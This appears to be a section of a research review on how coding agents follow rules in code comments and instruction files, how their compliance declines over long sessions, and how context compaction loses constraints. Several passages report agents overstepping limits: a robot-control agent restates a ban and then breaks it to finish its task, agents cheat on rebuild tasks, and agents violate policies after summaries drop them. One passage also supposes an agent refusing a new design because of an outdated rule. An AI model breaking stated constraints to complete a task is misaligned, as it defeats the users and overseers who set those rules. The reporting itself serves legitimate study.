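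Earlier models often relied on comments even when they contradicted the code. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models predicted the output of short Python programs with and without such misleading comments. The comments didn't change what the programs did, but they lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points. GPT-4o dropped from 64.5% to 45.7% on one of the two problem sets, and telling it to ignore all comments raised its accuracy only to 45.9%. Reasoning step by step helped more, reducing the average relative loss from 24% to 15%.

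Lam and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Most false text affected these models less, but some failed badly when a comment gave a plausible but wrong hint about the result. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, fell from 100% to 72% on the same problem set, while DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point. Alibaba's QwQ-32B mostly gave the right answer but produced more than 32,000 tokens on four of the 479 problems. In one of these runs, it calculated the correct output, generated doubts about it because of the hint, and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

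All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The models also had to predict what code does, not edit it. Still, the experiment suggests that a false comment can be worse than none. Imani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect comments made models write much worse unit tests, while missing comments had little effect. Pan and colleagues similarly found that comments about a different problem did more harm than random text.

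Sources disagree on how well agents keep comments up to date. Software Mansion's guide claims that language models do it more reliably than human developers, but offers no measurements. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of GitHub pull requests, found that agents sometimes updated comments but often failed to update everything related to a change. Instruction files become outdated in the same way.

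Preventing the agent from editing a HUMAN spec block stops it from weakening a rule to suit its code, but also from correcting an outdated rule. Suppose the team later adds a preconditioner, a step that speeds up the solver, that needs a small dense matrix. The block still forbids every dense conversion in the file, so an obedient agent will refuse the new design or work around it. The convention therefore needs a person to read the agent's proposals and act on them.

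### From influence to obedience

The experiments so far show that comments influence the code a model writes, but not that an agent will obey a prohibition in a comment for hours when breaking it would make a failing test pass. The comments in Pan and colleagues' study helped the models solve the problem, which they were already trying to do, whereas a prohibition often rules out the easiest solution.

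Studies of working agents offer only indirect evidence. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 557 real coding sessions and found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation. This is a bad sign for the HUMAN spec convention, which requires that kind of check. However, the study tracked only documentation files, so it couldn't detect an agent reading comments in source code.

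*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) found that comments that control tools, such as `# noqa`, which makes a style checker skip a line, had a negligible effect on how agents worked. Those comments are meant for other programs, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would respond to a comment marker defined in their instruction file.

There seems to be no published experiment that directly tests whether agents obey requirements in comments, or how often they delete them. It would not be hard to design one. Take a repository like the finite-element code, with tasks in which the easiest fix breaks the rule, and run the same agent under five conditions:

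| Condition | Instruction file | Solver file |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing about matrices | No comment |
| Plain comment | Nothing about matrices | The rule as an ordinary comment |
| Marked comment | Clause on HUMAN spec blocks | The rule as a HUMAN spec block |
| Instruction file only | The rule itself | No comment |
| Both | The rule and the clause | The rule as a HUMAN spec block |

The condition without a rule shows how often the agent would have complied anyway. Comparing the plain comment with the marked one isolates the effect of the convention. Comparing the marked comment with the instruction file shows whether placing the rule near the code makes up for the agent seeing it later and from a lower-ranked source.

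Each session should run to several hundred tool calls, with opportunities to break the rule near the beginning, middle and end. After every edit, a program would look for dense conversions and check that the block was still there and unchanged. Huang and colleagues judged each rule in their benchmark as passed, failed or not applicable, and this experiment also needs a "not applicable" category for sessions that never touch matrix code. The log should also record whether the agent had opened the solver file before each violation, to distinguish an agent that ignored the comment from one that never saw it.

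Two further tasks would test the convention itself. In one, the user asks for a complete rewrite of the solver file, and the test is whether the model keeps the block. In the other, the block is out of date, and the model should leave it alone and propose a change.

Edits within a session influence one another, so it is safest to treat each session as one observation. If 80% of sessions were free of violations in one condition and 90% in another, the experiment would need about 200 sessions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

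### Which rules belong in comments

Until someone runs such a test, the choice of where to put a rule depends mostly on when the agent will encounter it. According to *ContextCov* (2026), agents violate instructions sometimes because they fail to attend to a relevant rule, and sometimes because they prioritize finishing the task or following patterns in the surrounding code. A comment beside the function should help with the first problem, because it is among the last things the model reads before the edit. It may help less with the second. Stating the reason for the rule could help there, though nobody seems to have measured this for comments.

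The advantage disappears if the agent doesn't read the comment. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found three whose prompts require the agent to read code before editing it. One of them, OpenCode, warns the model that an edit will fail if it hasn't read the file, but the program doesn't track what the model has read. Even an agent that opens the file may load only the lines it needs, so a comment directly above the function is more likely to be read than one at the top of a long file.

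Comments also share the version history of the code. A developer who goes back to last year's release also gets last year's requirements, and a reviewer sees changes to a HUMAN spec block in the same diff as the code changes. An instruction file in the repository has these advantages too, but a system prompt that an operator keeps elsewhere does not.

Code comments are poorly suited to rules that concern several files. Software Mansion's guide describes a developer who was adding image controls to SimCam's graphical interface, unaware that the product also had a command-line interface. The command-line version allowed only five fixed values for the padding around an image, which conflicted with the new zoom control. A comment in the command-line code would not have helped, because the developer had no reason to open that file. Copying the rule into every file it might affect means that each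 copy can go out of date separately.

Requirements in comments can also be lost when someone replaces the code around them. If an agent deletes an old solver and writes a new one in another file, it deletes the requirement too unless it moves the comment. Arman and Molybog saw a related loss when they had one model describe a source file and another rebuild the file from the description alone. One recurring fault was that descriptions left out a constraint the original code had enforced, such as a ban on modifying an object after its creation.

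The sparse-matrix rule therefore belongs in two places. The general ban on dense conversion belongs in the project instruction file, where it also covers new files and callers outside the solver. The solver's precondition belongs in a marked comment directly above the function, with the memory figure that explains it.

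## How compliance changes over a session

A developer who has put the sparse-matrix rule in the right places still needs to know whether the agent will obey it as often late in a session as at the start. Three studies from 2026 tested how compliance changes as a session gets longer. McMillan measured session length by the number of functions an agent wrote during a single task. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, used the number of turns in a scripted debugging conversation. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MTAC-IFBench*, used the number of turns in software projects whose users kept adding requirements. Compliance fell in all three studies, but the drop ranged from zero in one model to more than 50 percentage points in another.

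### File size and position

McMillan ran Claude Code 1,650 times on two web applications, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction file, CLAUDE.md, required the tracking comment `// @tracked` in every function, and a program checked all 16,050 functions that the agents wrote or changed. The rule is trivial to follow, but it clearly goes against the agents' default behavior, because they wrote the comment in none of the 1,669 functions they produced without an instruction file.

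With the rule in place, Sonnet 4.6 complied in a little under two thirds of functions. Changing the layout of the instructions made no detectable difference:

| What changed | Levels | Compliance rate at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, one quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
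| Number of instruction files | One, two, four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 64%, 64% |

The evidence for "no effect" in these rows is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and the number of files. For the first two, McMillan calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit none. The data favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and the number of files, the experiment could only rule out differences of more than about six percentage points.

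The experiment tested a modest range of layouts. A 250-line file has two to three thousand tokens, so moving a rule from top to bottom shifts it by about the length of one source file, which is a small distance in a session of 100,000 tokens. The experiment doesn't cover the 5,000-line instruction files that some repositories have, but a developer with a CLAUDE.md of ordinary size should expect little benefit from rearranging it.

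The task mattered far more. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 71% of functions when it built a new analytics dashboard and to 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar, although both tasks produced a similar number of functions. The rate may have been lower for the sidebar because it was the only task that consisted mainly of changing existing code, but the two tasks also differed in many other ways.

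### Decline within a single task

To look for a within-session decline, McMillan put the functions in the order in which the agent had written them. On average, each further function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a compliance rate of 90% corresponds to odds of 9. The odds at one function divided by the odds at the function before it is the odds ratio, here 0.944. After n more functions,

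odds = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ.

From a starting rate of 90%, fifteen more functions give odds of 9 × 0.944¹⁵ ≈ 3.8, or a compliance rate of about 79%.

This calculation illustrates the size of the effect, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular session. The 90% is an assumption, and the odds ratio is an average over tasks that behaved very differently. Repeating the calculation with the odds ratio for each of the three longer tasks gives a wide range:

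| Task | Odds ratio per function | Where 90% ends up after 15 more functions |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a login system | 1.005 | 91% |
| Reworking the sidebar | 0.955 | 82% |
| Building the dashboard | 0.831 | 36% |

The decline was also uneven. In the login task, compliance fell early and then recovered, which is why its odds ratio is close to 1. Extending the average formula to a hundred functions would put compliance below 3%, but nothing in the data supports that figure.

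Compliance also depended on the kind of file. In McMillan's dashboard task, compliance in files for components, the reusable pieces of a web page, fell from 98% among the first three functions to 66% among functions 4 to 15 and 14% among functions 16 to 23. Files that define whole pages or their layout kept a high rate throughout. Agents tended to write more of those files late in a session, so the overall rate rose again towards the end even though compliance in the dashboard's components was still falling.

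About two thirds of the sessions with the rule had at least one function without the comment, and in half of those the first omission came by the fourth function. Early omissions would be common even if compliance never declined. At a steady compliance rate of 85%, an agent has a 48% chance of omitting the comment at least once in four functions. After the first omission, agents still added the comment to 55% of functions, so they hadn't dropped the rule altogether.

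McMillan noticed the decline while inspecting the data and had not planned to test for it. Chance is an unlikely explanation given the large number of functions. The decline may instead reflect a change in the kind of function the agent was writing, which the experiment can't separate from the effect of session length. The decline also appeared in the second application (odds ratio 0.934) and with Claude Opus 4.6 (odds ratio 0.971).

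The other main limit is that the sessions were short. Each consisted of one request, which the agent carried out without further input, and half took 14 or fewer rounds of tool calls. The study therefore covers only the first part of what a developer would call a long session.

### Decline over many turns

Gamage tested longer conversations, but with simpler work. In each of 4,416 trials, a model helped investigate a fault in a web application, using simulated tools that returned prepared logs and files. At turn 2, the user told the model to read a policy file with eight rules and acknowledge them. Three rules required every reply to include an opening label, an incident number and a closing marker. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

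The user asked for a detailed report on the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial, and a program checked that report against all eight rules. From turn 6 until that request, the user only asked the model to continue. The experiment covered twelve models, usually with 30 trials for each combination of model, depth and set of tools.

Compliance declined most in Mistral AI's Mistral Large 3. The table shows its results with only the basic tools. The third row is an average calculated from Gamage's figures.

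| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Average of all five prohibitions | 95% | 87% | 81% | 80% | 79% | 71% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gamage's headline result is that compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33% between turns 5 and 16. This was the worst result among the five prohibitions, for which average compliance fell from 95% to 80% over the same turns. Compliance stayed at 100% for the opening label and the incident number, and at 93% or higher for the closing marker.

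Gamage reports a p-value below 10⁻³³ for Mistral Large 3, but that test compares how often the model broke prohibitions and requirements overall. A separate test of whether compliance with prohibitions fell faster than compliance with requirements as the conversation grew gave a p-value of 0.040, just under the usual threshold. The decline for bullet points is large enough to be convincing, but the general claim that prohibitions fade while requirements persist has much weaker support.

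Other models didn't follow one pattern. Compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10% between turns 5 and 25 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, but the model also left out the required closing marker in more than half of its reports at every depth. Compliance by Nvidia's Nemotron went up and down. Google's Gemma 4 31B had only two violations in 363 trials. For the remaining eight models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke any rule. With the basic tools, the share of reports that did so rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 and from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku between turns 5 and 25. GPT-4.1 showed no clear trend, and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every report.

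To turn such figures into a limit that operators can use, Gamage defines a "safe turn depth", the point at which compliance with a rule drops to 50%. If tₖ is the last tested turn with compliance above 50%, tₖ₊₁ is the next tested turn, and Cₖ and Cₖ₊₁ are the compliance rates at those turns, then

safe turn depth = tₖ + (Cₖ − 0.5) / (Cₖ − Cₖ₊₁) × (tₖ₊₁ − tₖ).

For Mistral Large 3 and bullet points, the two turns are 10 and 13, with unrounded rates of 53.3% and 36.7%. The result is 10 + (0.033 / 0.167) × 3 ≈ 10.6 turns. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns, so the estimate is rough.

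"Safe" overstates the reliability at this depth, where the model breaks the rule half the time. No tested depth would be safe for a developer who wanted 95% compliance with this rule, since Mistral Large 3 was already down to 73% at turn 5. The formula would work equally well with 0.95 in place of 0.5, and a threshold like that makes more sense for a rule such as the ban on dense matrices.

The model in Gamage's experiment received the rules by reading a file, so they arrived as tool output and stayed at turn 2 while the conversation grew. Gamage presents the results as evidence about system prompts, but in this respect the rules resemble a source comment that an agent reads once and never reopens. The results may be weaker evidence about an instruction file that the harness places in a user message. Gamage chose only formatting rules, eight in all, because a program can check them reliably.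 It is unknown whether compliance with a ban on revealing passwords, or on dense matrices, fades at the same rate.

Many of the models were already old when the trials took place in spring 2026. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 from the first half of 2025.

### Decline while requirements accumulate

The projects in MTAC-IFBench are closer to ordinary development. Each begins with a basic version of a program, such as a web page or a data-analysis tool, and the user then asks for new features over five to ten turns. A repository policy file, such as CLAUDE.md, contains up to eight rules for the whole project. In each turn, the user may add or replace up to two rules, and every rule stays in force until the user replaces it. For example, a rule might require a backup before each change to a file or exactly four comment lines in every code file.

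Wen and colleagues ran 11 models in Claude Code on 100 projects, which averaged 7 turns and 91 constraints each, or about 13 constraints per turn. Scripts checked the simple constraints. For the rest, a judge agent, which is a language model with tools, inspected the code and the session record.

For each group of turns, the table gives the percentage of constraints that the model met and the percentage of turns in which it met all of them. The bottom row averages the published figures for all 11 models.

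| Model | Turns 1–2 | Turns 3–4 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 7–8 | Turns 9–10 | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8 / 27.6 | 80.8 / 9.7 | 77.9 / 4.8 | 78.0 / 5.8 | 76.1 / 2.6 | 80.4 / 12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4 / 19.0 | 79.1 / 6.5 | 76.8 / 3.5 | 76.4 / 3.3 | 76.2 / 2.3 | 78.6 / 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6 / 28.1 | 74.9 / 9.1 | 67.7 / 2.4 | 61.7 / 0.0 | 58.2 / 0.0 | 71.0 / 11.1 |
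| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4 / 4.5 | 67.8 / 2.0 | 62.5 / 0.0 | 59.8 / 0.0 | 49.7 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 1.9 |
| Average of 11 models | 77.9 / 14.4 | 73.0 / 4.9 | 69.1 / 1.6 | 67.3 / 0.9 | 63.2 / 0.4 | 71.4 / 6.1 |

The per-constraint compliance rate fell in every model, but the leading models mostly levelled off. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell almost six points by turns 5–6 and less than one point after that. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate began at nearly the same level and fell 23 points. A test of only the first two turns would therefore have rated the two models about equally reliable.

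The share of perfect turns fell much more steeply, partly because later turns have more constraints to meet. If a model meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, raising the number of constraints from 10 to 16 cuts the expected share of perfect turns from 11% to 3%. This share can fall even when the model follows each constraint as reliably as before, so the per-constraint rate is the better measure of whether compliance is falling.

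Comparing the two rates also suggests that failures cluster, with several violations in some turns and none in others. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the best average, 80.4%. (Several of the benchmark's creators work at Zhipu AI.) With 13 independent constraints, that rate would predict about 6% perfect turns (0.804¹³), but GLM-5.2 achieved 12.7%. Early turns explain part of the difference, because they have fewer constraints and supply most of the perfect results. Clustering may explain the rest, since one careless edit can break a naming rule, a length limit and a backup rule together.

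Failures also concentrate on particular rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of instruction files for coding agents, found that compliance with single instructions was strongly bimodal, with the instructions falling into two distinct groups instead of spreading around one average. An agent with an average of 80% could therefore follow four rules in five almost always and the fifth almost never. Developers who know only the average can't tell which group their rule belongs to.

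Only the longest projects reach turns 9 and 10, so the last group of turns covers different projects from the first, which limits comparison between them. The automatic verdicts agreed with human reviewers on about 92% of a sample of constraints. That is good for single constraints, but errors add up over a whole turn. If the checks wrongly failed 3% of the constraints that a model had met, a turn that met all 13 of its constraints would be scored as perfect only 67% of the time. The true share of perfect turns may therefore be noticeably higher than the table shows.

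The harness also affected the decline. Most of the eight models tested in both harnesses declined less in OpenCode than in Claude Code, which Wen and colleagues attribute to how OpenCode manages context. GLM-5.2, for example, started lower in OpenCode, at 80.6%, but lost 6 points by the last turns, compared with 10 in Claude Code.

### Whether the instruction file slows the decline

Wen and colleagues report that compliance declined much less over the turns for rules in the policy file than for rules in user messages. They conclude that developers should keep important constraints in the policy file.

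This comparison involved different rules. Those in the policy file applied from the beginning and never changed. Users introduced theirs later and sometimes replaced an earlier rule, and the models followed replacements less reliably than additions. The smaller decline in compliance with the policy file's rules could result from their stability as well as their placement.

In a further experiment on 30 of the projects, Wen and colleagues moved the same rules from the policy file into the system prompt or the first user message. Compliance was usually somewhat higher with the policy file than with the other two places, which gave similar results. They published only the average over all turns, so it is unclear whether compliance also declines more slowly when the rules are in the policy file.

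An ordinary document in the repository may not have the same advantage. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss models on 194 matched pairs of work tasks, in which a rule appeared either in an internal document or in the user's own words. The larger model broke the rule in 65% of tasks when it was in the document and in 13% when the user stated it. In a second condition, designed to make the agent persist with its work, these rates rose to 90% and 16%. Unlike a policy file, an internal document doesn't enter the context until the agent opens it, so in some of these tasks the agent may never have seen the rule.

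### Functions, turns and tokens

The three main studies all describe a decline over "length", but they measured different things:

| Study | Unit of length | Range | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMillan | Functions written after a single request | 1 to about 25 in most sessions | One |
| Gamage | User turns, most of them a request to continue | 5 to 25 | Eight, unchanged |
| Wen and colleagues | User turns, each asking for new features | 1 to 10 | About 13 on average, increasing over time |

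The studies measure session length in units that can't be converted into one another. The whole decline McMillan measured took place within what Wen and colleagues would count as one turn. By the end of turn 1 in their benchmark, an agent may have written a dozen functions, and its compliance with some rules may already have dropped. In Gamage's conversations, 25 turns produced at most about 35,000 tokens because the simulated tools returned short texts. A coding agent can reach that total by reading a few long files.

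Tokens seem the natural common measure, and Gamage found some support for using them. In a statistical model with 4,004 observations, the number of tokens in the context predicted violations, while the turn number added nothing. To vary the two separately, Gamage added 20 long tool descriptions to some trials, which increased the context at turn 5 from about 2,600 tokens to 12,600. At that turn, Mistral Large 3's compliance with the bullet-point rule was 50% with the extra descriptions and 73% without them. By turn 13, however, compliance was 37% with or without them, even though one context was still much longer. The number of tokens can't be the whole explanation, at least for this model and rule.

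These declines begin after relatively few tokens. Gamage's longest conversations would fill less than 4% of a one-million-token context window, so compliance had fallen long before a harness would have needed to compact the conversation.

The length of a very long session can also be measured by how many times its context has been compacted into a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* describes agents that had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first user message. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. The number also varied greatly by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out an average of 2.7 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.5.

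These figures measure whether a rule was still in the context, not whether the agent obeyed it. In the runs where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. So compaction didn't start this decline, though it can make a decline permanent.

### Newer models

None of the three main studies included the leading models of late 2026, and their exact figures probably don't apply to those models. Mistral Large 3's fall to 33% is a poor guide even to other models of its own time, since Gemma 4 31B hardly declined. The variation between models is the result most likely to hold for newer ones, because it appears in every study that compared several models, so a team that changes its model should measure the decline again.

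Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model McMillan tested, added the tracking comment to 82% of functions, compared with 68% for Sonnet 4.6 under the same instructions, but its compliance fell faster within a session. The model itself may not have caused either difference, because it needed a newer version of Claude Code, which turned on adaptive thinking by default. In about a quarter of its trials, Opus 4.7 responded with a question instead of code.

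In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (October 2026) reported a much flatter curve for seven models from that year. They tested ordinary chats, each with one lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. A reply counted as a success only if it followed the rule and answered the user's latest question. The average success rate was 91% at turn 3 and 90% at turn 12. Most individual models changed very little, and with only 25 conversations per model at each depth, a single reply could move a model's rate by four percentage points.

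Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, falling from 64% to 54%. It also lost 23 points in MTAC-IFBench. Because the two studies used different tasks and rules, its unusually large decline in both suggests that how much compliance drops over a long session depends partly on the model itself.

Zhu and Yuan also tested the other six models up to turn 50, using only rules about numbers, format and logic. Success was 94% at turn 12, 96% at turn 30 and 90% at turn 50. Each figure comes from 72 replies, so the drop after turn 30 is a difference of four replies. The models followed rules about numbers least often, at 79% by turn 50, although they could still state every one of those rules correctly when asked. So most models of 2026 still follow a single rule well after dozens of turns in a conversation without tools. Coding agents have more rules to follow and much more text to read between them, which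 may be why Wen and colleagues found larger declines in models of the same generation.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026), a preregistered study, tested whether coding agents follow written rules less closely as a session goes on. Dhuri gave four agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, a one-page rules file and a series of three-step programming tasks. If compliance fell, automatic checkers should have flagged more new defects per 100 added lines in the third step than in the first. The rate rose by 2.2, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 5.0, so the result was inconclusive.

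Dhuri read all 31 places that the checkers had flagged in the finished programs, and every one was a false alarm, including those in programs written without the rules file. The agents already avoided these defects by default, so the checkers had no real violations to count at either step, and a larger sample would not have helped. To find out whether the newest models' compliance declines over a session, a study would need a rule that goes against the models' defaults, like McMillan's tracking comment, and sessions much longer than three steps. Dhuri had also planned runs that restated the rules at every step, but did not carry them out.

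## Why compliance falls, and whether repeating the requirement helps

Whether it is worth restating the sparse-matrix rule during a long session depends on why agents stop following it. Putting back a rule that has dropped out of the context should help. For violations of a rule that is still there, four competing explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When violations should become more common | What restating the rule should do |
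|---|---|---|
| The model's attention spreads over more text | As the context grows | Restore most of the lost compliance |
| The model imitates earlier lapses | Once the history or the code contains a violation | Help partly, since the bad examples remain |
| Old instructions interfere with new ones | After the user changes a rule | Help if it makes clear which version applies |
| Finishing the task takes priority | Whenever the rule makes the task harder, even early on | Little |

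### Attention spread over more text

Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention. To produce each token, a model gives every earlier token a relevance score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The weight determines how much a token contributes to the next computation step. Suppose the sparse-matrix rule is a single token with a score of 8 and every other token scores 0. The rule gets 23% of the weight among 10,000 other tokens but only 3% among 100,000. With a score of 12, it would still get 62% among 100,000. Real models compute many sets of weights in many layers, so no single percentage describes a rule's influence. The example shows only that a longer context can reduce a rule's weight, and that a high enough score can largely offset the reduction.

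In Gamage's tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the drop in compliance depended on the content of the added text, not just its length. Adding 20 descriptions of cloud tools raised the share of reports that broke a rule by 12.7 percentage points on Gemini and 7.3 on Llama. In further trials, Gamage replaced these with descriptions of monitoring probes that had the same structure but no content about cloud operations or security. The replacements were longer, at 620 tokens each compared with 482, but produced only 38% of the original effect on Gemini and none of it on Llama.

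The content of the added text therefore mattered more than its length, at least in these two models. This is consistent with the formula, in which text with higher scores takes more weight from the rule. In the example above, the rule would keep 23% of the weight after 10,000 tokens that each score 0, but only 4% if they each score 2. If this is what happens, rules would be harder to maintain in coding sessions, because nearly everything the agent reads is related to the task. But Gamage couldn't measure attention weights through commercial APIs, and calls the explanation a hypothesis. The control also left out Mistral Large 3, the model behind the study's headline result.

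Researchers had seen similar losses before anyone ran coding agents for hours. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that models recall material from the middle of long inputs less reliably, drift from their system prompts within a few turns, and perform worse in multi-turn conversations. A 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues found that models followed a user's stated preference less often when even a few turns separated it from the next question. This research, mostly from 2024 and 2025, established the problem in conversations and controlled tasks, but not in long programming sessions.

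### Imitation, old instructions and pressure to finish

Models also tend to continue patterns already in their context, including their own mistakes. Once a reply contains bullet points, every later request includes an example of the forbidden format. Gamage acknowledges that this could inflate the measured decline. It could also explain why requirements held up better than prohibitions, since a reply with the required incident number gives the model an example to copy, while a reply without bullet points does not. Gamage proposes separating imitation from dilution by giving a model a long history with no violations and checking whether compliance still falls. Nobody appears to have run that experiment yet.

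In code, the bad example also outlasts the conversation, since a dense branch stays in the solver file, where another agent may copy it the next day. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) recommends closely monitoring contexts in systems with several agents, because one agent can inherit another's drift through the text it receives.

An agent may also break a requirement because an older, conflicting instruction still influences it. Suppose the user first allows dense matrices in small tests and later bans them everywhere. Both messages remain in the context. Wen and colleagues found that models followed instructions that replaced earlier ones less reliably than instructions that added to them. This fits the explanation, but it is indirect evidence, since a replacement may also require the agent to undo existing work. Conflicting instructions can't explain the decline in Gamage's trials, where the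 rules never changed.

Finally, an agent may know the rule and still break it to finish the task. Xu and colleagues studied coding agents that write programs to control a robot arm. The arm had to move an object, and the prompt prohibited touching an obstacle. The agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra avoided the obstacle in only about 34% of episodes. Its reasoning showed that it had identified the obstacle, and it would restate the ban before violating it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent treated completing the task as its only objective.

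Priorities are probably not the whole reason, because they also report that the model had no notion of a route that would clear the obstacle. An agent that can't find a way to comply will fail no matter how highly it prioritizes the rule. The same could happen with the solver, because adding a dense branch takes a few lines in a file that is already open, while the proper fix requires finding where the calling code builds the matrix.

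### What happens during compaction

Compaction can remove the rule from the context altogether. The details vary between harnesses, but the procedure has the same basic steps:

1. **Trigger.** The harness compares the size of the context with a threshold. The default in Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* is 90% of the context window. Codex lets users set a lower threshold but caps it at 90%, according to *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026), so a session with a window of 256,000 tokens compacts at 230,400 tokens at the latest. In Claude Code, the threshold depends on the model and the configuration.
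2. **Summary.** The harness asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the session. Anthropic lists what Claude Code's summary keeps: the user's requests and intent, key technical concepts, files with important code snippets, errors and their fixes, pending tasks, and current work.
3. **Replacement.** In Claude Code, the summary replaces the conversation. In Codex, it replaces the model's replies and the tool outputs but leaves the user's messages word for word. A later post on the same site, *Behavioral State Decay*, puts the limit for those messages at roughly the most recent 20,000 tokens.
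4. **Reloading.** Besides the main CLAUDE.md and up to five recent files, Claude Code reloads general rules and the agent's own notes from disk. It also restores skills that the agent has used, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total.
5. **Continuation.** The agent resumes work from the summary and the reloaded text.

A sparse-matrix rule in the main CLAUDE.md therefore comes back immediately after compaction, while one in the `solvers` folder's CLAUDE.md returns only when the agent next works in that folder. If the developer typed the rule into the opening message, Claude Code keeps it only if the summary includes it. Codex is more likely to keep it, but if the session is still too long after compaction, Codex cuts the earliest messages first, and users tend to state their rules in those messages.

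A model summarizing a session has to anticipate what the agent will need. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes the summary as a prediction about the rest of the session, and also as a new text that can change how settled or important something seems. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that the harness commits to the summary before the next request arrives. If the agent has spent two hours on documentation, a rule about matrices looks irrelevant, and the summarizing model can't know that the next request will concern the solver.

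*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found only one agent, Gemini CLI, that prompts the model after compaction to check whether the summary has lost critical information. Claude Code users can specify beforehand what the summary should keep, such as every rule about the solver, by adding instructions to the `/compact` command.

### How often summaries lose constraints

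Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens and found that, on average, only 17% survived compaction. The rate varied widely, from 7% to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini alone, depending on the setting. They also examined 126 constraints that occurred naturally in GitHub issues that coding agents had worked on, and no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them.

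Losses were much smaller in real sessions with Claude Code. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tracked 269 constraints from 44 sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. Feature requirements raised this average. Summaries dropped only 6% of them, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of statements about what the agent should leave alone. The agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the code it has already written, but it may have no other record of a lost prohibition.

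Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive summarization. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, putting "This is an important constraint:" before a rule raised one model's retention from 9% to 22% in one type of session. Rules near the end of the history usually survived more often, perhaps because they were closer to the request for a summary. Retention reached about 90% in some histories of 10,000 tokens, which suggests that a summary is more likely to keep a rule if the history is compacted early. However, compacting early also means more summaries, and each one can lose something.

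*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) showed that these losses change what agents do. Chen gave seven models a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, then harmless tasks, and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, the models broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Chen had a model check a subset of the summaries. In that subset, agents never broke the rule when the summary still contained it, and broke it 38% of the time when it didn't.

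A further test makes it fairly clear that the missing rule caused the violations. When Chen gave Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of trials. When the same summary included the rule, it never did. Summary quality mattered more than which agent used the summary. GLM-5.1 violated rules in 7% of trials with its own summaries but in 53% with summaries by a DeepSeek model.

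The losses mainly affected rules that the models wouldn't have followed unless told to. Violations rose by 50 points for arbitrary company policies but by only 6 points for safety norms such as not revealing private data. The sparse-matrix rule belongs with the company policies, since nothing in a model's training teaches it to avoid dense matrices generally.

The exact rates probably don't apply to coding sessions, because Chen forced the summaries to be very short. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Claude Code's summaries can run to thousands of words, so they probably lose less.

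Chen also tested the rule in different locations, using three models. Compaction had no effect on violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool output. A source comment has the same weakness, because the model reads it as tool output.

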